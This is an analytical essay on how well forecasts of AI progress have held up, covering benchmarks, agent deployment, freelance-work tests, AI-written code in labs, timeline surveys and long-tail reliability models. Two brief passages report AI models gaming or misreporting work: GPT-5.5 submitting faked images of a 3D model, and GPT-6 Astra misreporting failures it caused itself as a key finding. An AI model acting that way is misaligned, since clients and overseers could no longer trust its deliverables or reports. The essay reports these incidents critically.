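Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research institute, later compared their median forecasts with the results. The first five rows are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
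|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real faults in Python programs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
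| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(OpenAI's o3 model raised two of the starting scores at about the time of the survey, to 71.7% on SWE-bench and 24% on FrontierMath.)

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too cautious on two and too hopeful on one. Their largest error was on Cybench, where some had not extrapolated the existing trend and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The OSWorld result shows that one of Karpathy's complaints, about agents' ability to use a computer, was already becoming outdated when he made it.

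Revenue is a closer measure of deployment than any test score, and the revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, because the three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

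The forecasters underestimated AI's sales even though they were not skeptics of the technology. The AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They underestimated sales but overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score is

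(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

One-year forecasts about AI sometimes predict events too soon. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It attributes the misses mainly to timing. In 2018, for instance, it forecast that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but that took until about 2022. In the report's analysis of its forecasts up to 2024, they scored 75% on what companies would build and adopt, but only 38% on geopolitics and investment. Events that need a government or a second company to agree seem to take longer than expected, as Waymo's absence from New York also suggests.

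### What companies let agents do

Benchmark scores are weak evidence of how much freedom an agent has at work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, analyzed the 86 systems already in production or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems.

Almost all of these were narrow deployments. Of the surveyed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had fixed the sequence of work in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get approval from health insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides only how to do each part. Just one of the 20 could explore without a set plan, and it worked in a sealed-off environment where automatic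 tests checked its changes.

The fallback was usually a person. About three-quarters of the teams that described their checks relied on people to judge the agent's output. Just over half of the agents served the company's own employees, partly because mistakes there do less harm and an expert is nearby. One agent that investigates software failures could write reports for engineers but not change the running system. AT&T took the same approach with its operator service in 1992, choosing a task that suited the technology and keeping a person on call.

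The interviews also suggest why coding agents came first. A coding agent can compile a program and run its tests, so it can find many of its own errors within seconds. Few other kinds of office work have anything like a test suite. The insurance team, for example, may learn of a mistake only when an approval is delayed or someone loses money.

Agents could do more than the ten-step limit allowed, even in 2025. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they deliberately gave up some capability to keep control, and the researchers think human checks may last as a design choice. The survey also drew on the researchers' professional networks, and it closed at the end of October 2025, just before coding agents improved sharply.

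The restrictions have since loosened in some places. By October 2026, the average OpenAI researcher's agents were running for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Running time doesn't measure the quality of the work, and OpenAI is not a typical employer, but agents that stopped for a person every ten steps could not have run for so long.

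### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) comes closer to testing general digital work. It gives agents 240 real freelance projects, worth more than $144,000 in total, in 23 fields including architecture, video, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work, and human judges compare this with what a professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

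The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects. A later system built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.17%, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had doubled roughly every three months for a year, but it can double only once more because it cannot exceed 100%.

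Some of the improvement came from the software around the models. For the July round, the testers added a second agent that played a demanding client. It checked the files against the brief and sent the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The testers also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. These changes matter less for forecasting than for comparing models, because a company that deploys an agent can add a checker too, and $150 is little to pay for more than a day of a professional's work.

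American export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects. If the model had failed all of the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%, still well above the next-best model's 8.3%.

The testers also tried replacing the human judges with AI, which overestimated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a three-dimensional model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model. So a client who hires an agent with a 41% success rate still has to inspect all of its work, which in many fields takes professional software and some skill. Clients who can judge a result at a glance will benefit long before the others.

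The index covers a broad range of subjects, but each project starts with a complete brief, and the agent does not have to keep a client happy for a year or work out what the client should have asked for. Longer tasks are usually harder for AI, as they are in programming, but that pattern did not hold for these projects. An agent might manage a long project and fail at a short one.

Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI suddenly masters small sets of tasks ("crashing waves") or improves steadily at most tasks ("rising tides"). Workers made more than 17,000 evaluations of AI output on over 3,000 text tasks from their own occupations. The study found substantial evidence of rising tides and little of crashing waves. Such broad gains would count against the idea that AI can only ever be useful in a few niches. Robots, by contrast, became very good at welding car bodies but made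 little progress with loading machines in small workshops. However, the study covered tasks that a model can do in text, and a job also includes deciding which of those tasks to do.

### Inside the companies that build agents

AI companies are the most favorable workplaces for agents, because their staff know the tools best and much of their work is code. The best-known forecast about coding was also about these companies. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve.

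Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was almost certainly wrong, since programmers who follow the tools closely date the major change to November 2025 or later. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions that September. That is a year after Amodei's later date, though the company may have passed 90% well before then. A forecaster could score his prediction as wrong for the industry and, for his own company, as too early by a year at most.

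The filing measures who wrote the code, and other measures give a very different impression of how much of the work AI does. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's study of its own researchers, provides the most detailed of these.

| Company and period | What it measured | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Code contributions that Claude wrote | over 90% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | AI research and development work that Claude led, under supervision | 26% |
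| OpenAI, October 2026 | Delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished unaided | 46% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | The same, for tasks of four to eight hours | 35% |
| OpenAI, August to October 2026 | Success at watching training runs for problems | 79% |
| OpenAI, August to October 2026 | Success at writing code that serves models to users | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Code changes that still needed a person to steer or contribute | about 88% |

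Anthropic's 90% and Google DeepMind's 88% are compatible because a person can decide what a change should do and correct it twice without typing any code. AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Many people took "AI will write 90% of the code" as a forecast about programmers' jobs, but it only covered who would type the code.

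OpenAI's 79% and 25% come from the same group of agents over the same months. Watching a training run means comparing measurements with expected values, and a person can catch false alarms. Code that serves models has to be correct and fast inside a large system that changes constantly. These differences may explain the gap, but OpenAI's figures can't confirm it. Either way, an average success rate for "AI research" would describe neither job well. A forecaster who wants to know when agents will take over a role has to look at the tasks they are worst at.

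The trend is steep. OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March 2026, and for the longer tasks it was 13%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) noted OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the models. People who learn which tasks an agent can do will raise its success rate even if the agent stays the same. That learning counts as progress for someone forecasting useful deployment, but it gives no information about the tasks that people have learned not to delegate.

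Agents that fail at half of their tasks can still be very useful. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would in theory have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The same researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas they sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

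Outside those companies, Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models jobs such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards for employees. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work would still have been sent back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return any answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

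Models did better on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. Epoch AI had already dropped chart-making, a basic task, from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these newer models did not meet the standard for employees either.

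Evidence in this field goes out of date quickly. On November 8, 2026, a reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues cited 2.5% as the best result on the Remote Labor Index. The best result had been 16.1% since July, and Anthropic published a result of 41.3% on November 9.

### The dates now

Nobody has deployed an agent that can do any job a remote worker could, so no such agent has arrived earlier than forecast. Forecasters can still move their dates in either direction, and in late 2026 several moved them much earlier.

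The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10. All its authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down a great deal. Previously, the earliest forecast among them gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The group's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had also set it in 2027, so the forecast moved later and then returned to 2027. The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The evaluation group METR made an estimate of this kind in November, putting Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but it had not run a controlled experiment.

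Others give much later dates. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gave his date in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November. The table also includes the forecasting group Sentinel, whose previous date was 2031.

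| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Half said by 2030 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee | About 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) |
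| The institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. Replacing the best AI researchers covers one occupation, while the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the slowest one. The institute also asked its panel to assume the event would happen this century, so its forecast excludes any chance that it never happens. Some of the remaining disagreement is about how quickly a capable system spreads from one kind of work to the next.

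The panel also gave its dates when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was no higher than about 4%, and that score has since risen about tenfold. Some members would probably give earlier dates now, though the panel might not move far if its members were thinking about the slowest occupations. The AI Futures Project has the opposite weakness. It revised its forecasts within months because of rapid recent progress, and Hunt and Hunt's readers would have had similar reasons for confidence in 1985, just before the growth in robots collapsed.

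Altman's agents did not join the workforce as employees in 2025, so the "year of agents" was wrong as a forecast of general digital work. Since then, results have mostly matched or exceeded forecasts, even optimistic ones, and forecasters have been moving their dates for broad digital work earlier. General deployment of self-driving cars has repeatedly slipped, but for digital work, the better bet at the end of 2026 is that the median forecasts from a year earlier were too late. The AI Futures Project's forecast will be the first of the new ones to come due, at the end of 2027.

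## Correcting the record for selection and for the number of domains

Some of the forecasts in the earlier sections come from panels that answered a fixed list of questions. Others, such as Musk's deadlines and Gates's dates for speech, are on record because people kept repeating them. Learning from old forecasts requires asking why people remember each one, because a biased sample can make forecasters look too hopeful or too cautious when they were neither.

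### Why people remember some forecasts and not others

The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. A collection of AI predictions listed the bet as a forecast by Kurzweil and listed nothing for Kapor, according to *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts. A prediction that something won't happen by a given date is easier to overlook than a prediction that it will.

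AI Impacts gives other explanations for why early dates for human-level AI are easier to find than late ones. People who expect it within ten years have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in a century, and publishers prefer the more alarming book. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect human-level AI before then will mention it, and the others may not.

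The size of the bias is uncertain. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, where people answer whether or not they have something striking to say, and found that the median date in the statements was less than a decade earlier. But surveys have a selection problem too, because optimists are more likely to enter the field. In AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, people working on human-level AI were about two decades more optimistic than other AI researchers, who were more optimistic than outsiders. About 80% of the surveys on record covered these two groups, so comparing statements with surveys would miss most of this second bias. The researchers may also know more than outsiders, so the gaps are more like an upper limit on the bias than a measurement of it.

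People who compare forecasts with results often leave out narrow products that failed, such as driverless campus shuttles. Suppose experts expected 20 narrow products by 2020, and six arrived sooner, six arrived later and eight never arrived. Someone who looks only at products in use will conclude that half beat their forecasts, when the true share is 30%.

Sometimes a product succeeds that forecasters were never asked about. Underwood didn't ask his panel when a taxi confined to part of a city would arrive, so people judge the panel by the nearest question he did ask. Surveys of AI researchers have the same gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the surveys covered 32 tasks in 2016 and 2022 and 39 in 2023. One of the added tasks was building a payment website from scratch, which respondents gave at least an even chance of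 being feasible by 2028. There is no 2016 forecast for that task, so we can't tell whether researchers then would have put it decades away or only a few years away.

### Scoring the 2016 researcher survey

Scoring a complete list of forecasts, made before anyone knew the outcomes, avoids most of these problems. The 2016 survey provides such a list. Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers how many years it would take until each of the 32 tasks had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to, so the forecasts are about when a task becomes possible, not when AI is first used for it.

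*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) checked the median answers six and a half years later. Levermore allowed a year for a laboratory to do the work, and so counted the tasks that should have been feasible after five and a half years. The researchers had expected about nine, and ten had happened, with a plausible range of seven to 15 because many of the judgments were debatable.

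Levermore also calculated the researchers' Brier score. The researchers gave AI a 10% chance of writing simple Python programs within three years and a 50% chance within ten. Levermore rounded down between those points, so the forecast for year five and a half counts as 10%. AI could write such programs by then, which adds a penalty of (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. The forecast for folding laundry as well as a person counts as 50%, and AI could not do it, so the penalty is 0.25. The average over all 32 tasks is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

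Levermore first published a score of 0.19, then changed the verdicts on two tasks after the writer Scott Alexander questioned them. Counting high-school essays as achieved, which Levermore thought reasonable, would raise the score to 0.24. The researchers, as a group, had the pace about right, since shifting all their dates in either direction makes the forecasts worse. The score would have been about 0.26 if every wait had been 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if every wait had been two-thirds as long.

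They were much worse at saying which tasks would come first. Six tasks account for more than 70% of the total penalty, because each had a rounded forecast of 10% and happened anyway. They were writing Python, transcribing speech, answering two kinds of open-ended question, explaining moves in a game, and producing video of a scene from a new angle. Four others had a 50% forecast and did not happen: three video-game tasks and folding laundry. Text and coding ran ahead of the forecasts, and games and robotics ran behind. (The best-known miss, beating people at the game Angry Birds, probably happened because no laboratory seriously tried.)

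Levermore thought the researchers did know something about the order, because shuffling their forecasts among the tasks at random gave a worse score, 0.31. That was a single shuffle, though, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would happen, and so gave every task a 28% chance, would have scored

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 ≈ 0.22,

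almost the same as the researchers.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same 32 tasks separately in 2023 and found that the researchers had put six dates too early and six too late. For a repeat survey in the summer of 2022, by contrast, nine tasks had happened before the new panel's median dates, and none had happened late or on time. That comparison is unfair to the panel, because all its median dates were in 2024 or later, so no task could have been late yet. But eight of the nine had happened before the date by which the panel gave them even a 10% chance. If every task had reached its 10% date by the time of grading, about three of the 32 should have happened. Some of the nine had happened before the survey, including a program beating top professionals at poker in 2019, for which the panel's median date was 2027.

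Alexander suspects that many respondents give whatever number of years sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. This habit would have made their forecasts look accurate in 2016 and poor in 2022. The median forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys, half the six-year shift expected if respondents had always given the same number of years. One good score from 2016 is therefore weak evidence that researchers can predict when AI will be able to do a task.

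No one seems to have rescored the whole list since then, although 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years and so came due in 2026.

### Scores from forecasting contests

People on forecasting sites have more practice than survey respondents, and the sites keep every question, including the dull ones. In 2023 Metaculus analyzed its 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. The community forecast, which is the median with more weight on recent answers, had a Brier score of 0.207. A version that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. In simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

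Metaculus compared these scores with the same 0.25, but another baseline is harder to beat. According to Metaculus, about 70% of the questions on its main feed resolve No. If the AI questions followed the same pattern, always answering 30% would score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The community forecast was barely better than this baseline, and the weighted forecast was moderately better.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined a separate set of forecasts with prize money. Of 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto found no overall tendency to forecast dates or values too high or too low, but the forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in supercomputers and in the number of AI papers. Averaging all the questions would have hidden both errors.

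Forecasters in the largest study of long-range risks made similar mistakes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some subject experts and others superforecasters. On four questions about AI, three on test scores and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The superforecasters put the chance of AI winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI won one in July 2025. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

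Forecasters may still be underestimating AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, in which the experts' median forecast for METR's measure of how long a task AI can handle was 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By May 8, a model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

Complete lists of forecasts show no general bias toward caution or optimism. Recent forecasts of what AI can do with text, code and mathematics have mostly been too late. Forecasts that were too early tend to be about equipment, robots or industries that have to be built up.

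### The first of 20 domains and the last

Even unbiased forecasters will seem to predict narrow deployment too late and general deployment too early if people compare their forecasts for typical domains with the actual dates for the first and last domains where AI is deployed.

Suppose a forecaster predicts when driverless taxis will arrive in each of 20 cities (all the inputs here are invented). The forecasts are unbiased, the median wait in each city is ten years, and the waits are independent of one another. Each wait has a log spread of 0.6, meaning that its natural logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6. Since e^0.6 ≈ 1.8, each city has about a two-thirds chance of getting its taxis between 10 / 1.8 ≈ 5.5 years and 10 × 1.8 ≈ 18 years from now. This amount of uncertainty is realistic, since several median answers in the 2016 survey were five, ten and 20 years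 for the 10%, 50% and 90% chances, which implies a log spread of about 0.54.

The median date of the first arrival is the date by which there is an even chance that no city has taxis yet. If F is the chance that a particular city has them by then,

(1 − F)²⁰ = 0.5, so F = 1 − 0.5^(1/20) ≈ 3.4%.

On a bell curve, 3.4% of cases lie more than 1.824 standard deviations below the middle. The median wait for the first city is therefore

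10 × e^(−1.824 × 0.6) ≈ 3.3 years.

The last city is the mirror image, because all 20 must have arrived:

10 × e^(1.824 × 0.6) ≈ 30 years.

After three years, journalists would probably report that driverless taxis had arrived far sooner than the experts expected. Twenty-five years later, they would report that a car that can drive everywhere was still delayed. Both stories could appear even if the forecast for every city had been right.

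Real domains are not independent, because cheaper sensors would speed up deployment in every city and a national ban would delay it everywhere. Suppose that half of the variance comes from such shared causes. The log spread between cities is then 0.6 × √0.5 ≈ 0.424. With the shared causes at their middle value, the median time to deployment is 10 × e^(−1.824 × 0.424) ≈ 4.6 years for the first city and about 22 years for the last. Letting the shared causes vary hardly changes these medians.

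The number of domains matters as well.

| Domains | First, independent | Last, independent | First, half shared | Last, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1 years | 20 years | 6.2 years | 16 years |
| 20 | 3.3 years | 30 years | 4.6 years | 22 years |
| 100 | 2.3 years | 44 years | 3.5 years | 28 years |

General deployment needs all the domains, so the median forecast for it in the 20-city example should be 22 to 30 years. A forecaster who says ten years has made a mistake in going from one city to all 20.

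People seem to make this mistake when they answer surveys. In 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, but before the question about all occupations, respondents had estimated when machines could do four particular jobs and named one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports the same effect in the first survey. Thinking of the last job may have pushed the date back, which would be consistent with the 20-city calculation. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, and the two questions also differed in other ways.

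### What the number of domains leaves unexplained

The first-and-last effect does not explain forecast dates that recede as fast as the calendar advances from the start. In the example, a forecaster who has seen no taxis in a city after five years should move the median date only from year 10 to about year 11. If there are still none after ten years, the median should be about year 15. The remaining wait has then shrunk from ten years to five, and it stays at about five for the next decade, so even a good forecast will appear to slip to someone who follows only the late cities. But in the speech surveys, the average wait across the whole list of statements grew from 13 years to 19 between 1997 and 2009, which bad luck in a few domains cannot explain.

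Independent chance also fails to explain shifts in which most forecast dates move in the same direction. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey, and 15 had moved later. If each forecast had been equally likely to move earlier or later, independently of the others, the chance of at least 15 moving later would have been less than 1 in 200. Either something had slowed progress on all the tasks, which is hard to believe of AI in those years, or respondents were repeating a familiar number of years from the present.

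### Making the correction

Before using an old forecast, a forecaster should look for the full list it came from and count how many forecasts came true, failed or remain unresolved. If the only source is an interview or a press release, the date is probably bolder than most. Dates from different surveys are comparable only if the questions were worded the same way. In 2023, survey respondents who named the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance gave a median answer of 17 years from then, while the equivalent figure was 34 years for those who gave probabilities for fixed years. Switching from the first wording to the second could make a forecast appear to slip by 17 years with no change in opinion.

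The next step is to decide whether the event is the first of many, a typical one or the last, and to compare it with a forecast for that kind of event. In the example of 20 independent cities, a first arrival after three years is no reason to move the forecasts for the other cities earlier, but one within about 1.9 years would be, because it would have only a 1 in 20 chance if the forecasts were sound. The number of arrivals is usually a better test than the date of the first. After five years, two or three of the 20 cities should have taxis, and eight would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too late or that a shared cause had sped up arrivals in all the cities.

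The weak point is the number of domains, which nobody can observe. A forecaster can count one city as a single domain or split it into ten neighborhoods. Smaller domains share more causes, so the share of common variance has to rise with the number of domains. Both numbers are matters of judgment. Domains also differ in difficulty, and companies start with the easy ones, as Waymo did in Chandler. A forecaster who knows which domains are easy should give them earlier dates instead of treating an early start there as luck.

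## Estimating the long tail of rare cases

A car that can keep its lane, stop at red lights and avoid the vehicle in front can handle nearly every minute on the road. In the remaining minutes it may meet a mattress in the lane, a horse on the shoulder, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. These rare cases form the long tail. A driver may go years without seeing any particular one, but there are thousands of them, so a large fleet meets a few every day.

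According to the long-tail argument, general deployment of self-driving cars slips because engineers fix the common situations first, and each later fix removes a smaller share of the remaining failures. The cars also have to drive further to encounter each rarer situation. The acceptable failure rate stays at roughly what a competent person achieves, so the last part of the work takes much longer than the first. A company can avoid some of that work by choosing a domain where few rare situations occur, but not if its cars have to go anywhere.

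### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that progress there had been a "march of nines". Each nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, so reliability rises from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%. He said that every nine takes the same amount of work, and that his team got through two or three in about five years.

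That gives a simple formula:

time to target = time per nine × log₁₀(current failure rate / target failure rate)

Tesla's pace was 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. Suppose that a prototype fails on one ten-mile trip in ten, or about once in 100 miles (an invented starting point). Patel put human drivers at one mistake every 400,000 miles. The car then needs

log₁₀(400,000 / 100) ≈ 3.6 nines,

which would take six to nine years.

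A perfect demonstration is poor evidence of how reliable a system already is, because a car that fails on one trip in ten will still give one nine times out of ten. In about 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in a car from Google's self-driving project. He remembers the drive as perfect, and he thought the product was very close. The project, later renamed Waymo, took another six years to open a driverless service to the public.

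The formula's weak point is its constant. Karpathy offered it as an impression from one team, and he wasn't sure how many nines the team had covered. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, it may not take the same amount of time, because a company can hire more engineers and run more cars.

### How fast the surprises run out

A model of how often situations occur gives a firmer basis for the calculation. Sort the situations into kinds and rank them from the commonest to the rarest. In many collections, such as the words of a language, an item's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank. Suppose road situations behave the same way, so that the chance of the next case being of the k-th commonest kind is proportional to

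k^(−s), with s greater than 1.

If s is large, a few kinds account for nearly everything. If s is close to 1, the tail is fat.

The missing mass is the chance that the next case is of a kind the system has never met. After n cases, the system has probably met most kinds that have a chance above 1/n, and few of the rarer ones. The kinds above that line are those ranked up to about n^(1/s). Adding up the chances of all the lower-ranked kinds gives a missing mass proportional to

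n^(−(1 − 1/s)).

| s | Missing mass shrinks as | Experience needed for ten times fewer surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−2/3) | about 32 times as much |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 1,000,000 times |

Experience must grow exponentially for this to fit Karpathy's claim that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. With a fleet of fixed size and s = 2, each nine would take 100 times as long as the one before.

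Waymo's mileage with no human driver has so far grown about tenfold every 17 months, from the first million miles reported in Waymo (2023) to 271.3 million by June 2026. At that rate, a nine of missing mass would take just under three years if s is 2 and a little over four years if it is 1.5. Either pace would be somewhat slower than that of Karpathy's team. Nobody outside the companies knows the value of s.

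The growth cannot continue for long. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock. If Waymo drove all those miles for a year, it would have about 11,000 times its present experience. That would add two nines if s = 2, and about 1.3 if s = 1.5. If the tail is fat, driving alone will not get a general system to very high reliability.

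### Closed lists

The calculation is very different if the domain has a closed list of kinds. The table compares an open list with one that stops at the 100th kind, both with s = 2.

| Cases met | Missing mass, open list | Missing mass, 100 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 0.19% |
| 100,000 | 0.22% | 0.0001% |

The two lists look much alike for the first thousand cases. The rarest of the 100 kinds turns up about once in 16,000 cases, so after 100,000 cases it has probably appeared several times, and almost no new kinds are left. On the open list, one case in 460 at that point is still of a kind the system hasn't seen before.

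This is the mathematical argument for narrow domains. A welding robot faces a fixed list of cases because engineers decide what reaches it. AT&T's operator system, which handled five kinds of call, came close to having a fixed list.

Restricting a system to one place does not by itself make it possible to list every rare case it could meet. A car confined to Tampa can still meet a parade, a burst water main or a driver going the wrong way. Waymo's cars had years of practice on freeways before they drove into construction closures in 2026. A forecaster should ask who controls what enters the domain. A warehouse operator does, but a taxi company mostly doesn't, so its cars can still meet cases that nobody listed, though fewer than a general system would.

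### Counting the kinds seen once

A forecaster who has a log of cases can estimate the missing mass without knowing s. The Good–Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases seen.

Suppose a company logs 200 occasions on which its driverless cars stopped and asked for help (the numbers are invented):

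- 90 double-parked vans
- 60 roadworks
- 30 emergency vehicles
- 12 fallen branches
- 8 others, each of a different kind

Eight kinds appear exactly once, so the estimate is 8 / 200 = 4%. About one in 25 future stops will have a cause the company has not seen.

This works because the next case should be new about as often as a case removed at random from the log would be new to the other 199. The removed case would be new only if it was one of the eight, which would happen 4% of the time.

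A short log gives a rough estimate. The standard error here is about √8 / 200 ≈ 1.4 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 2% or 6%.

Two estimates taken at different times also give the exponent s. Suppose the log grows to 2,000 stops, 26 of them of kinds seen once. The missing mass is now 1.3%, so ten times as many stops have cut it by a factor of 3.1. That is close to the square root of ten, so s is about 2. To bring the missing mass down to 0.1%, 13 times lower, the company would need about 13² = 169 times as many stops, or about 340,000.

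The answer depends on how finely the company sorts its cases. If it treats a double-parked van and a double-parked truck as separate kinds, it will find more kinds seen only once. It is sensible to separate cases only when the system needs to respond to them differently. The rule also assumes that cases arrive independently, but one hurricane can fill a log with fallen branches.

The most serious gap in a log of requests for help is trouble that the software did not detect. A car that drives through a line of cones without detecting a problem does not request help, so the company has to find such cases by other means, such as police reports. Outsiders usually have only these other sources, so their estimates of a company's missing mass are much weaker than the company's own.

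### Miles needed to prove safety

Even a company whose cars have met every kind of situation has to show that they are safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a failure to show this. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, the chance of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. To have confidence C that the cars are at least as reliable as R, the fleet needs

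n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

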